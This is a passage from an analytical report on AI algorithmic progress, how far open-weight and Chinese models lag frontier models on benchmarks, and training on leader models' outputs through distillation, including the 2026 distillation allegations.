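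Gundlach, the lead researcher on the MIT paper, dates the smaller figure differently in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. He puts the 155-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, which is 1.58-fold a year, or a doubling every 18 months. He compares this with a public contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on fixed data. The contest records and earlier history imply that the compute needed fell about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.2-fold if better data and better use of it count too. The two rates match so closely partly by luck, because the 155-fold gain includes the switch to the Transformer and the contest starts after it.

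By the lag formula, a developer held at that scale would take nearly five years to close a tenfold gap in compute at a rate of 1.6-fold a year, or about three years at 2.2-fold. Neither rate includes post-training or distillation.

However, $10^{18}$ FLOP is tiny, about 1/35 of what a three-hour nanochat run uses. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is in a much better position. Suppose a leader trains a model with $10^{24}$ FLOP, and a new method then appears with a gain of 10 at that scale. If the gain were the same at every scale, a follower with $10^{23}$ FLOP could match the leader's old model exactly. If the gain grew with compute as the Transformer's did, the follower would get a gain of only 4.1 and need about $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, nearly twice what it has. Scale-dependence is therefore a severe handicap for a hobbyist but a moderate one for a well-funded follower.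 It also means that a follower gets more from its existing methods whenever its compute grows, and loses that benefit if export controls freeze its compute.

Once leader and follower both use Transformers, the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs no longer counts as better methods. The MIT paper illustrates this with a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency appears to improve 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. This probably helps explain why the "Secret Sauce" study credits so much to compute. The 809 models in that study date from 2022 to 2025, long after the switch to Transformers, and MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) reports that scale alone explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier across them.

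### How far the pattern generalizes

In the replies to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, one reader objected that two big changes are too few to predict a third. Another concluded instead that improvements made without more hardware will be modest, since nothing on the list apart from those two changes had a large effect.

Mixture of experts may belong with the scale-dependent changes. The MIT group gave it a constant gain of 2, taken from the literature. A reader pointed to experiments in which the gain was 3 when one parameter in eight was active and 6 when one in 32 was, provided that developers also used more training text per active parameter. Forethought cites two studies, one estimating a gain of 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other a gain of 20 at $10^{20}$, with both gains rising with compute. If these estimates are right, very small developers get little from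 the technique that did most to make DeepSeek-V3 cheap. DeepSeek trained V3 with over $10^{24}$ FLOP, more than enough to benefit.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that past progress favoured large runs and give an extreme case of how that could work:

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

Here $C$ is capability, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. With $T = 10$, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. A follower in that position would need more compute before it could benefit from the leader's latest ideas.

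But they also offer another explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their runs were getting larger. If so, a developer with a fixed budget would look for different methods, and the historical record would understate what that developer could find.

Better data might favour small developers. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports small-scale experiments that combined old and new training recipes, from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo 2, with old and new public datasets. The data mattered more than the recipes, though the article calls it naive to conclude that most progress before 2025 was just better data. Forethought cites a study in which filtering out poor text helped at low compute but hurt once there was enough compute to learn from all the text. If that holds, data filtering would help less as compute grows. Followers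 can also download many of the best filtered datasets.

### What it takes to discover a method

A follower can use a published method without repeating the research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who works at MIRI, tried to determine whether compute limits would slow the research itself. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the compute for all the experiments reported in the original paper and noted how much hardware they ran on.

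| Innovation | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Hardware speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into tokens) | $9.0 \times 10^{18}$ | 23 |
| Transformer | $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 85 |
| RMSNorm (a simpler layer normalization) | $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ | 149 |
| FlashAttention | $6.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO (spreads a model's memory over many GPUs) | Negligible | 50,000 |

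The Transformer, the most scale-dependent improvement, took about as much compute to develop as one three-hour nanochat run. ZeRO took almost none, because its inventors only had to show that a mathematically equivalent calculation ran properly. They needed a lot of hardware to do so, however. Nine of the 36 innovations were like ZeRO in needing little compute but a lot of hardware.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under a compute cap. Limiting researchers to either the compute used to train GPT-2, roughly $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half. He concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow innovation dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

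This count gives the Transformer the same weight as a minor adjustment, and it leaves out failed experiments, follow-up tests at larger scale, private methods and everything in post-training. But the published totals exceed what was strictly necessary, since researchers under a cap would use less compute. The compute used to develop new innovations has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take around $10^{24}$ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might slow progress.

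The Chinchilla rule shows how scale can matter for discovering an improvement. Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that Kaplan's advice wasn't corrected until 2022 because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many large runs. Anyone can now apply the corrected rule without repeating those runs.

Small experiments can also mislead. Someone who tested sparse attention only on the 50-million-parameter model would have dropped it. Josephson argues that this gives developers with a lot of compute a research advantage, and that export controls will therefore slow the discovery of the most valuable methods. The researcher Tom Davidson objected that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hadn't slowed even though few groups could afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson answers that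 a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal most scale-dependent effects. This seems right, but well-funded followers such as DeepSeek, which has thousands of GPUs, can also run experiments of that size.

The same logic makes scale-dependent methods hard to keep secret. Forethought points out that if nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly in 2026 that someone would notice. A follower should therefore find these methods easier to rediscover as its compute grows. Small scale-independent gains are harder to spot, so a leader that collects many of them could keep its advantage longer.

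### Post-training and reinforcement learning

None of these three studies covers post-training. They measure how well a model predicts text, which is a poor guide to how well it follows instructions or solves problems. Yet the MIT paper cites an Epoch AI estimate that the step to reasoning models brought about the same gain as ten times more pre-training compute, though such models cost much more to run.

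Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. A model too weak to ever succeed has nothing to learn from, so the method's benefits may depend on scale. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) offers some evidence that they do. It trained models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Larger models generally learned more from the same amount of compute, and a curve fitted to the smaller models predicted the largest model's efficiency well. However, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion one at first, because it could take more training steps with the same compute.

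*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that each method's success rate levels off at its own ceiling as compute grows. A method that looks better in a short run can have the lower ceiling, so a follower with only enough compute for short runs could choose the wrong method. Several popular adjustments mostly changed how efficiently the model approached the ceiling, though people had thought they would raise it.

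These results don't show how much reinforcement learning helps at each level of compute, which the MIT experiments measured for pre-training. Forethought had found no such measurement as of August 2026 and thinks one would be hard to make. Reinforcement learning comes last, after many other choices that affect the result, and much of its value probably lies in how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks, which has no agreed measure. Forethought still thinks it rather likely that the gains depend strongly on scale.

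Followers have a way around part of this problem, because they can apply reinforcement learning to a large open-weight model instead of pre-training one.

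## How far behind followers are on benchmarks

The lag formula predicts how long a follower should take to catch up. Researchers can also measure the lag directly from test scores and release dates, which developers usually publish. Estimates for 2026 still range from about five weeks to ten months, mostly because researchers use different tests and different criteria for deciding that a follower has matched a leader.

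### From two dates to a lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the simplest method. It measures the time between the first day the public could use a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) and the day a developer published the weights of an open model that scored no higher. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

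| Follower's model | Weights published | Lag on that day | Leader's model that starts the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

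Raschka names the leaders in the last two rows. The leaders in the other three rows are inferred from the dates, since counting back 71, 130 and 95 days gives the exact release dates of those models. Amazon is far richer than Moonshot, but its model was nearly three times as far behind, so money alone doesn't ensure a short lag.

The measured lag can depend a lot on how near-ties are treated. Epoch AI counts a follower as caught up if the difference in scores isn't statistically significant. By that rule, Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, although it scored about two points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI puts Llama's lag at zero, while Raschka puts it at 71 days.

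The estimated lag of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 varies widely depending on which frontier model the count starts from. It is 202 days from Grok 4, the last frontier model it beat on Epoch AI's index, and 173 days from GPT-5, the first with a higher score. But GPT-5 scored only 1.8 points higher, and the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.5's score is about 145 to 155. If a difference of up to three points counts as a tie, the first clearly better model was Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag is 70 days.

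A follower's lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though the model had not changed. The lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, so it is smallest on release day. If a follower releases a model every six months, and each is three months behind on the day it comes out, its lag ranges from three to nine months and averages six.

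A model's release date can be ambiguous. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled the model on 23 October, 12 days before it planned to publish the weights. Using the unveiling date gives a lag of 52 days. That date suits questions about competition, while the date the weights are published suits questions about misuse.

All of these figures are calendar lags, the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks, explains that researchers rarely measure how long a follower will take to reach the leader's current level because this is unknown until the follower gets there. Averaging only completed cases would make recent lags look too short, because the only recent models that followers have matched are the ones they matched quickly.

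### Three months, four months or seven

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Llama 3.1 405B matched the frontier for a few weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

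Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It resampled its benchmark data many times, recalculated the models' index scores each time, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is lenient, because a model can pass it while probably being somewhat worse. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

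Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The gap was longest before May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The comparison treats scores within one point of each other as equal. As of December 2025, when the data end, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

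One average is twice the other, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The stricter rule for ties explains part of the difference, judging by how a stricter rule changed the 2026 figure. Meta probably explains some of the rest, because its Llama models were strong open-weight followers in 2023 and 2024 but don't count as Chinese. Counting only Chinese models among the open-weight ones barely changed the 17-benchmark study's results for the period after July 2024, but it made the earlier gap notably larger.

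### One model with five different lags

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Until then, American officials and companies had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. The table shows how much K3's lag depended on the test.

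| Measure | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | None |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 months (from publication of the weights) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | More than 7 months |

Three of these figures come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026). In the two ranges, the short end is measured from the closest American model that scored above K3, and the long end from the closest one that scored below it. On FrontierMath, K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The blogger calculated the score on Epoch AI's index from the first few results, so it may have changed since.

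The Intelligence Index favours K3 because agent tasks and short coding problems, which are K3's strengths, make up 58% of its weight. Moonshot's own choice of benchmarks also favoured K3. It published results on 35, of which 24 tested vision or agent tasks and none tested hacking or long documents. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Epoch AI's index is probably a better guide to general ability because it has no hand-picked weights, though the Intelligence Index may better reflect what most customers want.

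### Public and private tests

*How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight and closed models on eight private benchmarks, whose questions aren't available to developers, and nine public ones. For each benchmark, the researchers set a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart. They then measured the time between the first closed model reaching each score and the first open-weight model reaching it. This gave about 110 measurements, most of them from data that Epoch AI had collected. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

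Benchmark targeting could produce this pattern. A developer can train on test questions that have leaked into its data, train on similar questions written for practice, or keep whichever version of a model scores best on the test. Suppose the leaders' score on a public test rises by two points a month, and targeting adds eight points to the follower's score. The follower then matches leaders' models four months newer than it otherwise would, so its lag looks four months shorter. Targeting would not shorten its apparent lag on a private test.

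Targeting benchmarks makes followers look closer to leaders only if followers do it more than leaders do, since equal targeting would roughly cancel out. The researchers think followers do. They speculate that the big closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers, and worry less about benchmark scores. They also speculate that the gap is larger on real work than on private benchmarks, because even private benchmarks resemble the tasks developers train on.

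The longer lags on private benchmarks could have other causes. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies for Chinese models to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, which could inflate OpenAI's scores. Public and private benchmarks also test different things. All three of the study's reasoning benchmarks are private, so if followers' models were weaker at reasoning, that would look like an effect of privacy.

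#### Government tests of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, dealt with the hosting problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud servers. It checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier and roughly level with GPT-5. But on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

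| Test | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 95% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly not | 46% | 63% |

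V4 Pro did much worse than Opus 4.6 on both tests with hidden questions, as one would expect if DeepSeek had targeted public ones. But it also did much worse on the hacking test, which is public. Both models get nearly everything right on the mathematics and science tests, so those tests can't reveal a gap. The gap is therefore probably larger on private tests partly because they are newer and harder. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have used the results to pick tests that made DeepSeek look bad.

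CAISI found a smaller lag, about six months, for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would mean a lag of three weeks to two months. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

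CAISI hasn't given a lag in months in its reports on Kimi models, but its results imply that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was more than five and a half months behind in software. The model solved 56% of the problems on SWE-Bench Verified, while Claude Opus 4, released five and a half months earlier, solved 67%. CAISI also found it behind the leading American models in hacking, but close to them in science and mathematics.

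*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.) The testers gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models took full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten tries. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average.

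Open-weight models were much further behind in hacking than K3 was in front-end coding, but the gap in hacking had been narrowing. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that on 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and on long simulated attacks it matched one released nearly seven months before it. The institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. It warns that the new figure doesn't predict how soon followers will match the jump in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

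### Why a 2.7% gap can be misleading

Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead of a length of time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", because the best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, which turns people's votes into chess-style ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

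The percentage has little meaning because the rating scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would reduce the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. The 39-point difference is meaningful. On the usual chess scale, it implies that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

People who vote on everyday questions may see little difference between two models that would perform very differently on a long software project. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a high Arena rating may partly reflect adaptation to the site. CAISI also uses a chess-like scale, but it bases its ratings on the tasks models solve. It rated V4 Pro at 800 and Opus 4.6 at 999, which means that Opus 4.6 should solve about three-quarters of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

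Score gaps are useful for following one measure over time. On Arena, the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 174 points in May 2023, 7 points in August 2024 and 49 points in March 2026. Converting these gaps to time would require knowing how fast the leader was improving, because a leader could take two months or a year to gain 49 points.

### Models the public can't use

The lags above are all measured between public releases, so they leave out any time the leader used its model privately. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 only for selected organizations. The blogger scaling01 notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation, employees had access from 24 February, though perhaps not to the same version. The public got a model of about the same ability, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score 161 on Epoch AI's index,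 while Fable 5 scored 160.

Counting from a model's limited launch or first internal use can add a lot to a measured lag. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5 after 175 days. If Mythos Preview was as capable as Fable 5, Ergo was 238 days behind Mythos Preview's limited launch and 280 days behind its first use inside Anthropic.

A hidden model doesn't change every follower's lag, however. Kimi K3 scored among American models from February and March 2026, so its calendar lag would have been the same if Mythos Preview had never existed. But a hidden model does change how far the follower still has to go. In July 2026, scaling01 projected from past trends that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its limited launch. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index in November, seven months after Mythos Preview's launch. That doesn't refute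 the forecast, which was for Epoch AI's index, where K3 had looked further behind.

Followers also keep models private, sometimes for longer than the leader does. One case in Ben Cottier's 2022 study of how models like GPT-3 spread was DeepMind's Gopher. DeepMind finished training it in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper, but did not announce it until a year later. The lag was therefore about 18 months by public dates. Meta's openly available copy of GPT-3, OPT-175B, came out two years after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier concluded that access to compute had been the main obstacle for developers outside the top companies, followed by expertise.

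Public lags are therefore too short only when leaders hold models back for longer than followers do. Leaders probably do at present. scaling01 guesses that American companies' more thorough safety testing might add about a month. It also thinks Kimi K3 looked close to the frontier partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models. Epoch AI also lists unreleased models as a reason its four-month figure may be too low. The bias grows when leaders delay releases, as some have reportedly done since November 2026.

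### Shorter than in 2023, with no clear trend since

Followers' lags almost certainly shrank between 2023 and early 2025. GPT-4 stayed ahead of every open-weight model for about 14 months, whereas DeepSeek-R1 took a little over four months to match o1-preview. Every measure that goes back to 2023 shows lags shrinking over this period.

The evidence since then is mixed. In the 17-benchmark study, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months to four, but its methods changed slightly in between, and four months is well within the uncertainty of the earlier estimate. Raschka's figures for the lag of the leading open-weight models fell from 130 days to 95 and then 64, though three releases are too few to establish a trend. UK AISI found that the lag in hacking had shortened.

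Lags have probably held roughly steady since early 2025, at two to six months on public tests and six to ten months on harder or private ones. The private figures are a better guide to what a follower's model can do, but they are based on fewer models and almost none cover the second half of 2026, so a recent change in the lag could have gone unnoticed.

The lag formula gives similar numbers. If the compute needed for a given score falls tenfold each year, which is a guess, and the follower's training compute quadruples each year, a four-month lag implies that the leader used about 3.4 times as much training compute as the follower has, and an eight-month lag implies about 12 times as much. Neither gap is surprising for a well-funded follower, although distillation could let a follower with much less compute have the same lag.

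A steady lag fits both the view that leads are short and the view that leaders stay ahead. According to scaling01, the length of software task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, has been doubling about every four months. A follower eight months behind can therefore complete tasks a quarter as long as the leader can. When the leader's model can complete a four-hour task, the follower's can complete a one-hour task. Eight months later the follower reaches four hours, as the first view predicts, but by then the leader has reached 16.

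## Training on the leader's outputs

A follower can make up for some of its shortage of compute by training on text that the leader's model has written. Unlike better algorithms and cheaper chips, this helps only while someone else has a better model and the follower can get answers from it.

### How answers become training data

In the original form of distillation, which three Google researchers described in 2015, the student model learns to match the probability that the teacher model gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal those probabilities. Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that people now usually use "distillation" to mean training on text from a stronger model.

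A developer collects questions, has a teacher model answer them, throws away the bad answers and trains a student model to predict the rest token by token. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples to distill R1 into smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts that at about 4 billion tokens. A teacher can also grade the student's attempts or write practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

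A model usually learns more from the teacher's written reasoning than from its final answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. After training on questions and answers alone, it solved 3% of GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. After training on reasoning from Gemini, Claude or GPT models, it solved 52% to 55%. The gain was much smaller on MATH, a harder set, where the score rose from 11% to 12–16%. Part of the GSM8K gain may have come from teaching the model to write out its working, which it could perhaps already do if asked.

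### What the follower saves

*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) splits the compute cost of distillation into running the teacher and training the student. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, a third of what training takes, so

$$C \approx 2 N_T D + 6 N_S D$$

where $N_T$ and $N_S$ are the active parameters of teacher and student, and $D$ is the number of tokens. With R1 as the teacher (37 billion), a student of 32 billion and 4 billion tokens, this gives about $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. At V3's rate of operations per GPU-hour, that's around 900 GPU-hours. DeepSeek needed 101,000 to train R1-Zero by trial and error. The true cost of distilling was higher, because DeepSeek discarded some of the teacher's answers and generating text uses chips less efficiently, but even a tenfold error would leave distillation far cheaper.

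A follower that buys the answers spends money on them instead of compute. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, so 4 billion tokens cost $8,800. At o1's price of $60 per million, they would have cost $240,000.

None of these figures includes the cost of training the teacher, so savings are smaller when one developer pays for the whole process. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) measured the energy used from start to finish and found that a one-off distillation is often less efficient than ordinary fine-tuning (further training on existing examples). Distillation becomes competitive when the developer reuses the teacher's outputs for several students.

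*Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) distills the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, a Swiss open model, into three smaller models. It uses the original distillation method, which trains the smaller models on the teacher's full output probabilities. Together, the three took less than 12% of the compute used to pre-train the teacher. They also took 2 to 10 times less compute than comparable small models that other developers had trained from scratch.

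Distillation also saves on collecting data. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, points out that Western developers pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars for experts who solve problems and write down their reasoning. He describes this as distilling from humans. Chinese developers could hire experts of their own, but a model's answers are much cheaper and nearly as good. (Beren works at Zyphra, an American company that also trains on other models' outputs.)

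The saving in experiments is harder to find. A follower that can copy good answers should need fewer trials to find out what good training data looks like, so it should use a larger share of its research compute for final training runs. Epoch AI checked this with figures that MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed when they went public. MiniMax used a larger share for final runs than OpenAI, but Z.ai didn't, and all three companies used most of their research compute for other work.

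### How much capability it adds

*DeepSeek-R1* compares two ways of training the same model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek trained one copy by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps and another on R1's 800,000 samples. The table also includes R1 and smaller students, with all scores in per cent.

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
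|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 32 billion, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 14 billion, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 7 billion, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5 billion, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The distilled copy scored higher on every test, with a 26-point lead on AIME. DeepSeek had earlier tried applying reinforcement learning directly to models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve, so imitation may be the only practical way for small models to learn this kind of reasoning.

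The smallest student shows how uneven the gains are. It beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AIME, 28.9% to 16.0%, but scored only 33.8% on GPQA, where Sonnet scored 65.0% and guessing among the four options would score 25%. A few billion tokens can teach a model a way to work through mathematics problems, but they can't supply much of the knowledge that comes from pre-training on trillions of tokens.

Epoch AI tried to convert such results into compute savings. It estimated that distilling R1 cut the pre-training compute needed severalfold judged on GPQA, and by several orders of magnitude judged on MATH. Savings across many benchmarks are probably closer to the GPQA figure. Olmo 3, an open model from Lambert's institute, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so sixfold is an upper limit on the savings from distillation.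 OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several times over without closing it.

### Where it works poorly

Models trained on a leader's outputs tend to be weak at recalling facts, and they may do better on familiar benchmarks than on other tasks. Lee, Zhou and colleagues warn in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* that heavy distillation makes models more alike and less able to handle complex or novel tasks. If followers distill more than leaders do, that could be one reason they trail further behind on private tests than on public ones.

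The best model available is also not always the best teacher. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs make the student worse, for reasons they can't predict. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, says that the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo, two of the leading open recipes for reasoning data, have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best.

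The main limit of distillation is that it can't replace reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of the gain in reasoning and coding. The student has to learn from its own attempts, and producing them takes most of the compute, so a follower can't save that compute by copying another model's attempts. Distillation does provide a starting point, because a model that already solves some problems has successes to learn from. Beren notes that this head start is useful but not essential, since R1-Zero learned to reason without one. In his experience, the usual bottlenecks are building varied practice tasks and checking answers reliably, which a developer must do for itself.

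DeepSeek's researchers concluded that surpassing the teacher model would probably take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. As a counterexample, Lambert says that Anthropic distilled Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its larger Opus models and that Sonnet was for a time the better model. But Anthropic also used its own data and iterated quickly, and a follower would have to add something of its own too. Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that copying gives a follower a better starting point for its next model, especially once AI does more of the research.

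### The allegations of 2026

Distilling one's own model, or an open-weight model whose licence allows it, is ordinary practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that frontier developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. American companies also learn from Chinese models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the post-training of its Inkling model. The dispute is about distillation without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, and Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that American companies treat Chinese distillation of their models as a breach of those terms.

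On 12 February, OpenAI sent the House of Representatives' China committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' capabilities (Taipei Times, 2026). Anthropic followed on 23 February with figures for three companies. In June it sent senators a letter accusing Alibaba of running a distillation campaign against Claude, which Constantin (2026) puts at nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June.

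Anthropic counted exchanges rather than tokens. To convert the February figures to tokens, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, and the table applies his assumption to all four companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Implied tokens | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion | Software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Coding by agents, use of tools |
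| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Coding, use of tools, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |

Lambert thinks the amounts of data MiniMax and Moonshot collected could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, since Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens of similar data. He calls DeepSeek's share negligible, but that may understate it, because it could approach the 4 billion tokens that turned Qwen2.5-32B into a strong reasoner. However, DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model by then, and it spread its requests over several purposes.

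Anthropic has an interest in how people read these numbers, because it competes with the four companies and favours export controls on chips. It argued in the same announcement that the campaigns strengthen the case for controls. It says it identified the companies with high confidence, partly from technical data that outsiders can't inspect. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank that promotes American technological leadership, collected the figures in an October 2026 report. The report's companion page, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, labels them "provider-reported allegations", not independently verified counts.

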